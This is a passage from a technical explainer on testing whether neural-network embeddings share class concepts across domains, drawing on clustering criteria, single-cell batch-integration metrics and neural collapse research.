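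A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, shape and share of the points. Extra clouds never make the best fit worse, so analysts usually choose their number with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity:

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, n is the number of points, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC.

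This makes the count depend on sample size. On a two-dimensional map, each extra cloud adds six parameters. Suppose giving photographed and sketched clocks separate clouds raises ln L by 0.05 per clock. With 200 clocks, the fit term improves by 20 and the penalty grows by 32, so BIC selects one cloud. With 1,000 clocks and the same network, the fit term improves by 100 and the penalty grows by only 41, so BIC selects two.

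The number of dimensions has an even larger effect. In a 512-dimensional embedding, a cloud of unrestricted shape has 131,841 parameters, so with 2,000 images in total, each additional cloud adds about a million to the BIC penalty. Analysts therefore restrict the clouds' shapes or reduce the dimensions first, and either choice can change the cluster count.

HDBSCAN defines clusters as dense regions surrounded by sparser ones. It builds a tree of clusters that split as the density threshold rises, keeps those that persist over a wide range of thresholds, and leaves the remaining points unassigned. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size rather than a number of clusters, so class balance matters. If the minimum is 50 and the test set contains 500 sketched clocks but only 40 sketched butterflies, the butterflies cannot form a cluster of their own, however far they are from everything else.

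Density is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so people often reduce the data with UMAP before running HDBSCAN. Amate, Lounissi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance*, describe a simulation study in which HDBSCAN improved markedly after UMAP, while k-means and hierarchical clustering did about as well without it. They left UMAP and t-SNE out of their own tests because the maps vary between runs and depend heavily on the chosen settings. Even if UMAP helps HDBSCAN recover known groups in a simulation, the cluster count may still be wrong in an embedding whose groups are unknown, and UMAP may have inflated the count for the radio-receiver network.

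Researchers sometimes use known labels to choose the number of clusters. Single-cell biologists, for example, often use Louvain clustering, which divides a neighbour graph into densely linked groups. A resolution setting controls the number of groups. In *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021) tried 20 resolutions and kept the one whose clusters best matched the known cell types. This is a fair way to compare embeddings, but when researchers choose the number of clusters using the labels, a match between that number and the number of classes is not evidence about the embedding.

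### What the same count can mean

With two classes and two domains, a count of two clusters is ambiguous. If the classes in the earlier example were 3 units apart and the domains 30, the silhouette rule would again pick two clusters, but one would contain all the photographs and the other all the sketches.

With more classes and domains, the same cluster count can have more explanations. With ten classes and three domains, 30 clusters fit both the aligned and the unaligned arrangement. Twenty clusters could mean that photographs and cartoons merge in every class while sketches stay apart, or that five classes merge across all three domains and the other five split into three clusters each.

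A table that breaks down each cluster by class and domain removes much of this ambiguity. The table below does this for two invented embeddings of the same 1,000 images, each with two clusters.

| Images | Embedding A, cluster 1 | Embedding A, cluster 2 | Embedding B, cluster 1 | Embedding B, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock photographs | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Clock sketches | 245 | 5 | 3 | 247 |
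| Butterfly photographs | 4 | 246 | 248 | 2 |
| Butterfly sketches | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Embedding A groups the images by class and embedding B groups them by domain. The table also shows the exceptions, such as the five clock sketches among the butterflies, which someone could inspect. For 30 clean clusters, however, even the table cannot distinguish the aligned arrangement from the unaligned one, because it does not record the clusters' relative positions.

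### Classes that do not form clusters

Comparing a count with C or C × D assumes that each class forms one cluster, or one in each domain. Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019) challenge this assumption in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*. They generated a dataset of two classes, one of which formed a single clump while the other formed two. They scored clusterings against the classes with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree about whether a pair of points belongs together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. With k = 2, k-means reproduced the classes exactly, with an index of 1 and a silhouette score of 0.61. With k = 3, it found the three visible clumps and the silhouette score rose to 0.75, but the index fell to 0.50. Choosing k by agreement with the labels would therefore have given two clusters, although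 three describe the data better.

Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in real measurements. The heights and weights of 400 men and women formed nearly a single cloud, while wrist-sensor recordings of people walking downstairs fell into roughly two dense regions. The same mismatches also occur in network embeddings. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) studied six image networks and found that a concept often occupies several groups and overlaps with other concepts. For instance, a network may separate nearby cars from distant ones, and one of the six partly confused cars with buses and trucks.

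Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, examined when one label produces several clusters. They trained image networks on broad classes that each contained four narrower ones, using only the broad labels. They then clustered the embeddings within each broad class and checked whether the clusters matched the narrower classes. The match was poor when the broad classes followed a natural hierarchy, but much better when the researchers grouped the narrower classes at random, so that unrelated things shared a label. They suggest that the simplest solution for a network trained on random groups may be to learn separate features for each narrower class. Similarly, if photographed and sketched clocks look different enough, a network could learn separate features for each, even though they share a label.

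The clusters also varied between training runs. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same network from three random starting points, and each run recovered the narrower classes about equally well. But the adjusted Rand index between the runs' clusters was low in most layers, so the runs grouped different images together. Agreement was high only in the last few layers of networks trained on the randomly assigned labels. These results suggest that a claim about finer structure, such as a class splitting by domain, should be based on several trained networks as well as several UMAP seeds. They do not show that the broad classes are unstable, because the clustering took place inside each broad class.

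A missing cluster is weak evidence that a network has not learned a class. In the same experiments, the layers and training methods that gave the best linear probes did not always give the best clusters. The map can also fail to show a cluster that exists in the embedding. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, check the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before drawing the map. For each point, they measure precision, the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall, the share of same-label points to which it is linked. If the graph does not connect the members of a class, no layout based on it can be expected to group them. If the graph does connect them but the map scatters them, the layout is the likely cause.

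### Measuring neighbours in the full embedding

Biologists have long faced this problem because they often combine cells from different laboratories. The cell type is the class, and the laboratory, donor or species is the domain. A batch is a group of cells processed together, and "integration" methods remove differences between batches while keeping differences between cell types. Luecken and colleagues compared 16 such methods on 13 tasks with more than 1.2 million cells in total. Some of their 14 measures score how well the batches mix, and the others score how much biological variation remains.

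Mixing has a simple measure, the share of a point's k nearest neighbours that come from another domain:

mixing(i) = (number of i's k nearest neighbours from another domain) / k

The score for a dataset is the average over its points. If the domains mix perfectly, it equals the other domains' share of the data, so 1,000 photographs and 1,000 sketches should give about 50 per cent. With 900 photographs and 100 sketches, perfect mixing gives about 10 per cent for the photographs and 90 per cent for the sketches, so it is better to report each domain separately. The statistical test kBET compares the mix of batches in each neighbourhood with the mix in the whole dataset. Luecken and colleagues run it within one cell type at a time, because a type can be more common in one laboratory than in another.

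The local inverse Simpson's index (LISI) expresses the same kind of information as an effective number of domains, as *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* explains:

LISI(i) = 1 / Σ p(d)²

Here p(d) is the share of point i's neighbourhood that belongs to domain d, with closer neighbours counting for more. An even mix of photographs and sketches gives 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. A neighbourhood with 90 per cent photographs and 10 per cent sketches gives 1.22, and one with only photographs gives 1. Replacing the domains with classes gives a class LISI, for which 1 is the best score. Analysts often rescale the domain LISI to a 0–1 range by subtracting 1 and dividing by the number of domains minus 1.

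Domain mixing alone says little about shared concepts. An embedding that scattered all its points at random would mix the domains perfectly. For a photograph, a more informative measure ignores all the other photographs and looks only at the k nearest sketches:

agreement(i) = (number of i's k nearest sketches that share i's class) / k

The chance level is the share of all sketches that belong to that class. The table shows the values the measures would have if there were equal numbers of clocks and butterflies and the clusters were much larger than the neighbourhoods. The swapped layout places each domain's clocks on top of the other domain's butterflies.

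| Layout | Neighbours from the other domain | Cross-domain class agreement | Domain LISI | Class LISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 50% | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped | 50% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Random scatter | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Aligned, in a rectangle | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Unaligned | 0% | Depends on which clusters lie nearest | 1 | 1 |

Only cross-domain agreement can distinguish the last two rows, but it can fail when the shift from photographs to sketches runs partly in the direction from clocks to butterflies. The rectangle then becomes a slanted parallelogram, and a photographed butterfly may lie nearer to the sketched clocks than to the sketched butterflies, even though the arrangement is aligned. Subtracting each domain's average embedding from its points before finding the neighbours removes the shift, provided that the classes have the same proportions in each domain.

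These measures lose much of their value when analysts compute them on a low-dimensional map of an embedding instead of the embedding itself. For example, *Online single-cell data integration through projecting heterogeneous datasets into a common cell-embedding space* calculates LISI from UMAP coordinates. *sciCAN* uses UMAP coordinates for silhouette scores, because the methods it compares produce embeddings of 20 to 128 dimensions and UMAP reduces them all to two. The resulting scores look comparable, but they measure the maps rather than the original embeddings.

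### Silhouette scores by class and by domain

A silhouette score can use classes or domains as its groups. A high score by class means the classes are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 by domain is supposed to mean the domains overlap. Luecken and colleagues compute the score by domain, s, within each cell type and report 1 − |s|, so 1 means perfect mixing. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals alone that used silhouette scores to judge mixing, and they argue that the practice should stop.

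Their main objection is that b, the average distance to the nearest other group, ignores every group farther away. Suppose that clocks come in four domains. Photographs and sketches overlap completely, as do cartoons and paintings, but the two pairs are far apart. If the average distance is 1 within each pair and 10 between the pairs, a photograph has a = 1 and, because sketches are the nearest other group, b = 1. Its s is 0 and its mixing score is a perfect 1, despite the large gap. Rautenstrauch and Ohler fix this by averaging b over all the other domains, which raises b to 7 and s to 0.86 and lowers the mixing score to 0.14. Their version also replaces Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths.

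The same failure appeared in real data. In bone-marrow samples from four donors at two sites, the usual score ranked embeddings with stronger differences between batches higher. For a large collection of breast cells, it ranked the embeddings in reverse order. It ranked embeddings of lung cells correctly but gave them nearly the same scores. The class version also had problems because it rewards round, compact clusters, and a class can be distinct without having that shape. It gave unintegrated and poorly integrated bone-marrow data almost the same score, although it ranked the breast-cell embeddings as expected.

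With only photographs and sketches, the nearest-group problem can't arise because there is only one other domain. A silhouette score is then a usable summary, but it still needs to be paired with a neighbour measure. Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend computing LISI within each cell type and pairing it with the adjusted Rand index. This combination ranked all their real and simulated datasets correctly. The pairing is necessary because an embedding can mix domains by destroying the classes.

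### Low mixing with high agreement

Two domains can correspond closely even when they hardly mix. Suppose a test set has ten classes, with 100 photographs and 100 sketches of each, and that on average only 0.3 of an image's 15 nearest neighbours come from the other domain. That is 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for perfect mixing. A neighbourhood with this composition has a domain LISI of 1.04. A map would probably show separate clusters for photographs and sketches.

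An analyst then finds each photograph's 15 nearest sketches. On average, 10.5 of them (70 per cent) share the photograph's class, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. All the sketches are far from the photograph, but those of its class tend to be closest.

A null test shows how likely such a result would be if the classes in the two domains were unrelated. The analyst leaves every embedding in place and shuffles the names of the sketch classes, so that all the sketched clocks might become "butterflies" and all the sketched butterflies "teapots". The agreement calculated with these names shows what an arbitrary pairing of the classes would produce. Over all possible renamings, the average in this example is exactly 10 per cent. After 999 random renamings, the p-value is:

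p = (1 + number of renamings that score at least as high as the real names) / 1,000

If no renaming reaches 70 per cent, p is 0.001.

The shuffle has to rename whole classes together. Shuffling the labels of individual sketches would turn every neighbourhood into a random mixture, so the scores would hardly vary from 10 per cent. Suppose an unaligned network happened to place two of the ten photograph classes nearest to the correct sketch classes. Its agreement would be about 20 per cent, which would look highly significant against scores that are always close to 10 per cent. But renaming whole classes at random produces two or more correct matches about 26 per cent of the time, so the result is unremarkable.

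This test needs more than a few classes. Two classes can be named in only two ways, so even perfect agreement between clocks and butterflies cannot give a p-value below 0.5. Four classes can be named in 24 ways, which allows a p-value as low as 0.042.

High agreement also does not show that the network created the correspondence. Clocks are often round in both photographs and sketches, so some of the correspondence may already be present in the pixels. Computing the same score on the raw images, or on the embeddings of an untrained network, gives a baseline for measuring how much training added.

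### What happened with cells

Work on single-cell foundation models shows why such a baseline is needed. These are large networks trained on millions of cells and meant to give useful embeddings of new data without further training. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, tested two of them, Geneformer and scGPT, on five datasets. On a UMAP of pancreas cells from five sources, cells grouped mainly by batch in both models' embeddings. scGPT's embedding partly separated cell types, while Geneformer's did not retain them. Selecting the 2,000 most variable genes separated cell types better than Geneformer on every measure.

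This gene selection also had the best batch-mixing scores on all five datasets, though a reader would have ranked the methods differently from the maps alone. Kedzierska and colleagues attribute the difference to calculating the scores in the full space.

Later comparisons of more models reach similar conclusions about mixing. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking of single-cell foundation models*, tested 13 models without further training. On stomach cells of 20 types from four batches, several models grouped the types well. The best had an adjusted Rand index of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for PCA on the most variable genes. Most of the models did not remove the batch differences, and some appeared to mix the batches only because their embeddings were poor. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single-Cell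 Data Analysis* also found that ten foundation models did not outperform specialised methods at correcting batch effects.

Training on class labels can change how domains mix. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions in network biology* reports that Geneformer's embeddings differed between whole cells and isolated cell nuclei, which yield fewer detectable genes. After further training to recognise cell types from whole cells alone, the model placed the nuclei in the embedding mainly by cell type. This is stronger evidence that classes correspond across domains than a map in which both domains had labels during training.

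Luecken and colleagues found that differences between species were among the hardest to remove, and the few methods that combined human and mouse immune cells also lost some of the finer distinctions between cell types. They note that these differences can count as unwanted variation or as biology, depending on the purpose. Similarly, a network that keeps photographs and sketches apart may be preserving something useful.

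Cell types can be matched across species without a large network. *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) used testis cells of seven types from eight mammals. The method ranks the genes within each cell, then averages the cells of each type in one species into a profile. Each cell from another species gets the label of the best-fitting profile. This method labelled cells more accurately than TranscriptFormer, a large foundation model, across all eight species. Much of the correspondence was therefore already in the gene measurements, so finding it in a model's embedding would not show that the model had learned it.

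Domains can look separate on a map but correspond in the full space, as happened with two collections of blood cells. Burns (2024), in *Respective PBMC datasets run through Universal Cell Embeddings*, embedded 11,990 cells from one dataset and 2,700 from another using UCE, a model that *Universal Cell Embeddings* introduced to give cells of different tissues and species a common embedding. On a UMAP, the datasets formed separate islands, though the cell types lined up between them. Burns then used an interactive tool to highlight each cell's nearest neighbours in the full 1,280 dimensions. For many cells, these included cells of the same type from the other dataset.

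A PCA of the same embeddings suggested why. The second component largely separated the datasets, so shifting one dataset along it would place it over the other. This is roughly the aligned arrangement, with a similar shift for every cell type. But Burns judged the neighbours by eye and did not calculate an agreement score. The smaller dataset's eight cell type labels can be reassigned in 40,320 ways, more than enough for a shuffle test. Repeating the calculation on the original gene counts would show how much of the correspondence came from UCE.

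## How training labels produce clusters without a shared concept

Training labels can produce class clusters by themselves. Suppose a network has a single output for "clock" and trains on labelled photographs and sketches of clocks. Training moves their embeddings towards the same region, and would do so even if the photographs and sketches had nothing in common.

### Why a shared label pulls embeddings together

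The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score by multiplying the embedding by that class's weights, w. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. With only clocks and butterflies to choose from, the loss for a clock falls fastest when its embedding moves by a small multiple of:

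(1 − p) · (w_clock − w_butterfly)

Here p is the probability that the network currently gives to "clock". The formula does not include the domain. If p is 0.9 for a photographed clock and 0.6 for a sketched one, the push on the sketch is four times as strong, but its direction is the same.

The two pictures could still differ in other directions, but most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that indirectly limits the length of the embeddings. A component that separates photographs from sketches without changing any class score lengthens the embedding but doesn't reduce the loss, so weight decay tends to shrink that component.

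### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described the end point of this process in 2020 and named it neural collapse. They saw it in image classifiers trained past the point where they stopped making errors on the training images. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) defines it as follows. All embeddings with the same label converge on their average, the class mean. The class means spread out until they are equally far from their common centre and separated by equal angles, and the last layer's weights line up with them. The network then assigns each input to the class whose mean is nearest its embedding.

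With ten classes, the angle between any two class means is about 96 degrees. Clocks therefore end up as far from wristwatches as from butterflies, so we can't use the distances between fully collapsed clusters to tell which classes are alike.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measure the degree of collapse by dividing the variance within classes by the variance between them:

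variance ratio = average of ‖h − μ_y‖² / average of ‖μ_c − μ‖²

In the numerator, h is an input's embedding and μ_y is the mean embedding of its class. In the denominator, μ_c is the mean embedding of class c and μ is the average of the class means. A ratio of 0 means that all inputs in the same class have the same embedding.

Many papers report a different quantity, called NC1:

NC1 = (1/C) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

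C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance matrix of embeddings around their class means, and Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class means. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like an inverse but is zero in every direction in which the class means do not differ. NC1 can therefore be near 0 even when photographs and sketches form separate clusters. For example, each class-domain pair in the aligned rectangle could be a single point, with clocks 10 units above butterflies and photographs 4 units to the left of sketches. Each point is then 2 units from its class mean, and each class mean is 5 units from the centre, so the variance ratio is 4/25, or 0.16. But NC1 is exactly 0, because all the variation within a class is horizontal and the class means differ only vertically.

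### A theory without inputs

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, propose a simple model of why collapse happens. They ignore the inputs and the layers that process them, and treat each training example's embedding as a free variable that training can place anywhere. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any embedding for any training input.

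Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed this model with a loss close to the one used in practice:

loss = average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

W contains the last layer's weights, H contains all the embeddings, b contains a constant added to each class's score, and the λs set the strength of the penalties. If W and b are fixed, the part of the loss that depends on one embedding is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. The label is the only property of the example that affects this function, so all examples with the same label have the same lowest point.

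Zhu and colleagues prove more than this. If the classes have equal numbers of examples and the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, every solution with the lowest possible loss satisfies:

h(k,i) = √(λ_W / (λ_H · n)) · w_k

With n examples per class, the embedding of example i in class k does not depend on i, so photographed and sketched clocks have identical embeddings. If the embedding has more dimensions than there are classes, the loss also has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck.

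Zhu and colleagues tested how little the inputs matter in real networks by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Large enough networks memorised the labels without error, and their embeddings collapsed into one cluster per label. Each cluster contained an arbitrary mixture of airplanes, frogs, ships and the other classes. Embeddings of training data can therefore collapse into clusters even when the members of each cluster share only a label.

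The model leaves out constraints that real networks have. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) includes the input data and finds that in a two-layer network, the embeddings of a class may converge on a single direction but keep different lengths. Zhu and colleagues found collapse with three training algorithms and concluded that the choice of algorithm does not matter. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) disputes that conclusion.

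### Cats labelled with ships

If only the labels mattered, classes that share a label should become indistinguishable. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by making the labels disagree with the natural groups in the images. For a version they call Coarse CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into five pairs by their position in the class list, regardless of meaning:

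- airplane and dog
- automobile and frog
- bird and horse
- cat and ship
- deer and truck

Fine CIFAR-10 splits each CIFAR-10 class into two at random, giving 20 labels. Each airplane image, for example, is equally likely to be labeled "airplane 1" or "airplane 2".

They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on each version and measured the average squared distance between embeddings from every pair of groups. On Coarse CIFAR-10, the embeddings eventually formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts. On Fine CIFAR-10, they moved towards 20 clusters. But in both cases, ten clusters matching the original classes appeared earlier in training, so the embeddings reflected the natural structure of the images before they showed the effect of the labels.

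The natural structure was also still present at the end of training. Even after 1,000 passes through the Coarse CIFAR-10 training data, cats were much closer to ships, which shared their label, than to anything with a different label, but they were closest to other cats. In the network trained on Fine CIFAR-10, the two halves of each original class also stayed closer to each other than to other classes, though by a smaller margin than before.

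Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten original classes from the network trained on five labels. Within each merged class, they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE and used k-means to find two groups. They treated the ten groups as new labels, trained a linear probe on the full embeddings to predict them, and tested it on the original test set. Because the groups had no class names, the team tried every way of matching groups to classes and reported the highest accuracy. It was above 93 per cent, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

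If each merged pair had collapsed to a single point, no classifier could have exceeded 50 per cent accuracy, because it could get only one class in each pair right. The test also guards against the groups being an artifact of t-SNE, since such groups would not have predicted the original classes of new images. The method did require specifying that each label covered two classes.

A theorem by Yang and colleagues supports the result in a simplified setting: a network with one hidden layer and inputs drawn from four well-separated clouds, two for each label. Under certain conditions on the data and the initial weights, gradient descent places inputs from the same cloud much closer together than inputs from different clouds with the same label.

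The hidden structure does not appear in every network. DenseNet, another image network, showed it on Coarse CIFAR-10, but VGG, an older design, did not, even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference. The strength of the effect also varied with learning rate and weight decay.

### One cluster with two groups inside

The five clusters in Coarse CIFAR-10 show that one cluster does not imply one concept. Cats and ships cluster together because they shared a training label, although no feature of the images would suggest grouping them. A cluster of photographed and sketched clocks could have the same cause. If both domains had labels in training, the training would tend to merge them anyway, so the merged cluster adds little support for a shared concept.

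The experiment also shows that one visible cluster can contain separate groups. Yang and colleagues' PCA map of all the training images had five clusters, but a t-SNE map of a single merged class had two. In the same way, photographed and sketched clocks could form two tight groups that would look like one on a map drawn to scale, because they are much closer to each other than to the butterflies.

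A ratio that Yang and colleagues used in their simulations can detect this. For photographs and sketches it would be:

domain ratio = average squared distance between photographs and sketches of the same class / average squared distance within a class-domain pair

A domain ratio near 1 means that the domains are not separated within the class. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.5 between images of the same class and domain, 2 between photographs and sketches of the same class, and 200 between classes. The domain ratio is 2/0.5 = 4, so the network still clearly separates photographs from sketches within a class, even though the classes are much farther apart.

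How thoroughly two groups merge may still be informative, because it depends on how similar they are. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using only the labels for the 20 official categories that group its 100 classes. Within one category of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles mixed but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs mixed with lobsters but not with the other invertebrates in their category. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes inside each group separated much better, in line with Nguyen and Kornblith's results. If photographed and sketched clocks mix completely in a network that keeps cats and ships apart even when they share a label, the shared label alone is a poor explanation for why the clocks mix.

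### Whether test embeddings collapse

Plots of class clusters usually show test images, while the theory of neural collapse and most experiments on it concern training images. Hui and colleagues argue that this difference is crucial. They define a weak and a strong form of test collapse, each of which must hold for a training set of any fixed size as training continues indefinitely. In the weak form, the network maps every new input to one of C points, where C is the number of classes. In the strong form, it maps each input to the point for its most probable class. They consider the strong form impossible in practice, because it would mean that a network trained on ten images could classify new ones as well as any classifier could.

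The experiments used three kinds of image networks and five datasets, and each network was trained until its loss was close to zero. The variance ratio became very small for training images in many but not all cases, and it stayed well above zero for test images in every case.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that collapse does extend to test images and even to new classes. Their measure compares two classes at a time:

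V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 · squared distance between the class means)

They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes from four image collections. During training, V fell both for new images of the same classes and for images of classes absent from training. For the absent classes, it fell further when the network had trained on more classes. They also proved an upper limit on V for new images, which approaches the value for training images as the number of examples per class grows.

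The two papers disagree mainly about what counts as "collapse". Galanti and colleagues show that V decreases, and their theory describes what happens as the amount of data grows. Hui and colleagues find that the variance does not reach zero with a fixed amount of data. Even in Galanti and colleagues' results, V for new classes stayed relatively large on every dataset except one of handwritten characters. Both papers agree that test embeddings can become more clustered without shrinking to points, which is useful to know when reading a plot.

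Hui and colleagues add that an accurate classifier will almost unavoidably group test embeddings by class to some degree, since widely scattered embeddings would lead to errors. If a network labels new clocks correctly in both domains, class clusters in its last layer are therefore unsurprising and add little information beyond the accuracy figures.

Clean class clusters on test images show that a network learned something general about each class, because a network that had memorised random labels would have no basis for separating new clocks from new butterflies. But a cluster can still combine images that share only a label. A network trained to give cats and ships the same label can learn what each looks like and then place new examples of both in one cluster. It could do the same with photographs and sketches of clocks.

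### Collapse in larger and more varied datasets

Complete collapse is less common outside small benchmarks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average spread of a class was less than a thousandth of the length of its mean embedding. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, embeddings within a class still varied substantially. The paper attributes this partly to data augmentation, which means training on cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of each image.

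*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examines collapse in four datasets where each class contains groups with different secondary attributes. In one, the classes are landbirds and waterbirds, and each can appear against land or water. These groups resemble class-domain pairs, although some are much rarer than others. The researchers expected the embeddings to collapse to class means dominated by the most common groups, but found no collapse when they fine-tuned pretrained networks for the usual length of time. They also describe earlier studies as divided, with one finding that collapse makes a network's representations of such groups less biased and another finding that it makes the groups harder to separate.

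A network fine-tuned on photographs and sketches may therefore finish training far from collapse. Training on the labels still pulls each class together, but differences between the domains are more likely to survive. They may also survive better in earlier layers. In a preliminary experiment on digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most completely, while the first layer collapsed least. Comparing several layers can thus help show where the domains merge.

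### Compression and new classes

Tight clusters sometimes go with worse performance on new classes, even though they can look like a sign of well-learned concepts. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with many different settings. All the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly and scored between 88 and 95 per cent on test images. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its embeddings of classes from other datasets.

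The effective dimension of the original class groups was among the best predictors of the probe's accuracy. This is roughly the number of directions in which the members of a class vary, counting only variation that matters for separating classes. On a conference poster, Chou and colleagues report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between effective dimension and accuracy on new classes, depending on the kind of network. Networks whose class groups had lost more dimensions were less accurate on new classes.

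The pattern also helped predict which of two published versions of an ImageNet network would do better on other image collections. In one pair, the version with the lower ImageNet accuracy (76.4 per cent, against 78.8) had less compressed class groups, and a probe on its embeddings identified car models with 52.9 per cent accuracy, against 43.4 per cent for the other version. Across 126 such comparisons, choosing by the geometric measures gave the better version 73 per cent of the time, while choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave it 37 per cent. The measures failed badly for some networks, including a large vision transformer for which they were right on only one of nine datasets.

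Chou and colleagues suggest that strong compression reflects dependence on a narrow set of features. But their evidence is correlational, and more dimensions are not always better, since untrained networks have high-dimensional class groups and generalise poorly. The finding also concerns new classes rather than new domains. When the researchers kept the classes the same and altered the images with noise, pixellation or brightness changes, the link with compression did not hold, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Moving from photographs to sketches also keeps the classes the same, so tight clusters of photographs do not reliably indicate that a network will fail on sketches.

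Hui and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained networks on broad labels, such as animals against objects, and then retrained them to recognise the original classes. More collapse before retraining led to lower accuracy afterwards. Galanti and colleagues, by contrast, link collapse to success on new classes, but they measure collapse in the new classes themselves, after training on many others. Compact groups are useful when they match the categories of the new task but harmful when they erase distinctions it requires.

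### Shared labels, separate labels and no labels

The same plot can support different conclusions depending on the labels used in training. If all clocks share one label, full collapse of that class puts clocks from every domain in one cluster, so merging is weak evidence of a shared concept.

Suppose the network has four labels: photographed clocks, photographed butterflies, sketched clocks and sketched butterflies. Full collapse would put the four class means at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The step from butterflies to clocks in the photographs would then be perpendicular to the corresponding step in the sketches. A boundary halfway between the two photograph clusters would pass through the middle of both sketch clusters, so a probe trained on the photographs would do no better than chance on the sketches. Training with separate labels therefore favours steps that are not aligned.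 But if the steps are parallel, or the two clock clusters are unusually close, the labels cannot be the reason.

Without labels, as in the contrastive training that Shen and colleagues used, clusters by class must come from the inputs and the training method.

| Training labels | Arrangement under full collapse | Evidence of correspondence between domains |
|---|---|---|
| One per class, shared by the domains | Merged | More thorough mixing than arbitrary pairs of classes show under one label |
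| One per class-domain pair | Unaligned and equally spaced | Parallel steps, or unusually close clusters for the same class |
| None | Not applicable | Mixing or parallel steps beyond those in the raw inputs |

### A control with mismatched class names

When the domains share labels, the natural control is to train a second network on the same images with the labels of the ten classes mismatched between domains. Photographed clocks might share a label with sketched butterflies, and photographed butterflies with sketched teapots. The network design and length of training stay the same. The shuffle test for cross-domain agreement renames the classes only after training, so it cannot show how the labels affected training.

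If the mismatched network's embeddings of test images also form ten tidy clusters that mix photographs and sketches, the original plot is not evidence of a shared concept, because the same clustering appears when the images in each cluster belong to different classes.

The domain ratio allows a finer comparison. In the mismatched network, its numerator is the average squared distance between photographs and sketches that share a label. If the ratio is 1.2 with the correct names and about 5 with mismatched ones, photographs and sketches of the same thing merge much more completely than arbitrary pairs do, and the shared label cannot explain the difference. If the ratio is about 5 in both networks, the correct pairing did not affect how well the groups merge. If it is near 1 in both, the test is uninformative, because the network merges anything with a shared label, as VGG did with cats and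 ships.

A mismatched network has to distinguish photographs from sketches to label a clock correctly, and this alone could keep the domains further apart. A fairer design matches five of the ten classes and mismatches the other five in the same network, so that both kinds of pair share an embedding that has to carry information about the domain. It then repeats the training with different choices of classes. As with the agreement score, an untrained network provides a baseline for the ratios.

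Recording the embeddings throughout training would be useful, because the natural classes in Yang and colleagues' experiments appeared before the labels had their full effect. If photographed and sketched clocks first moved together in a network whose mismatched labels push them apart, and only later separated, that would be better evidence of a correspondence than any merged cluster in a network trained with the correct labels.

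## Testing whether a classifier trained in one domain works in another

Training a probe on photographs and testing it on sketches is the most direct way to find out whether clocks correspond across the two domains. The probe's accuracy on the sketches is the cross-domain transfer. Because the probe is trained without labelled sketches, this accuracy depends on what the two domains share. The same test works with other labels and domains, such as true and false statements about different topics.

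Most probing experiments measure separability, which is a weaker property than transfer across domains. They train the probe on images from every class-domain pair and test it on held-out images from the same pairs. The invented figures below show how little separability reveals about transfer.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Unaligned embedding | Aligned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | New photographs | 98% | 98% |
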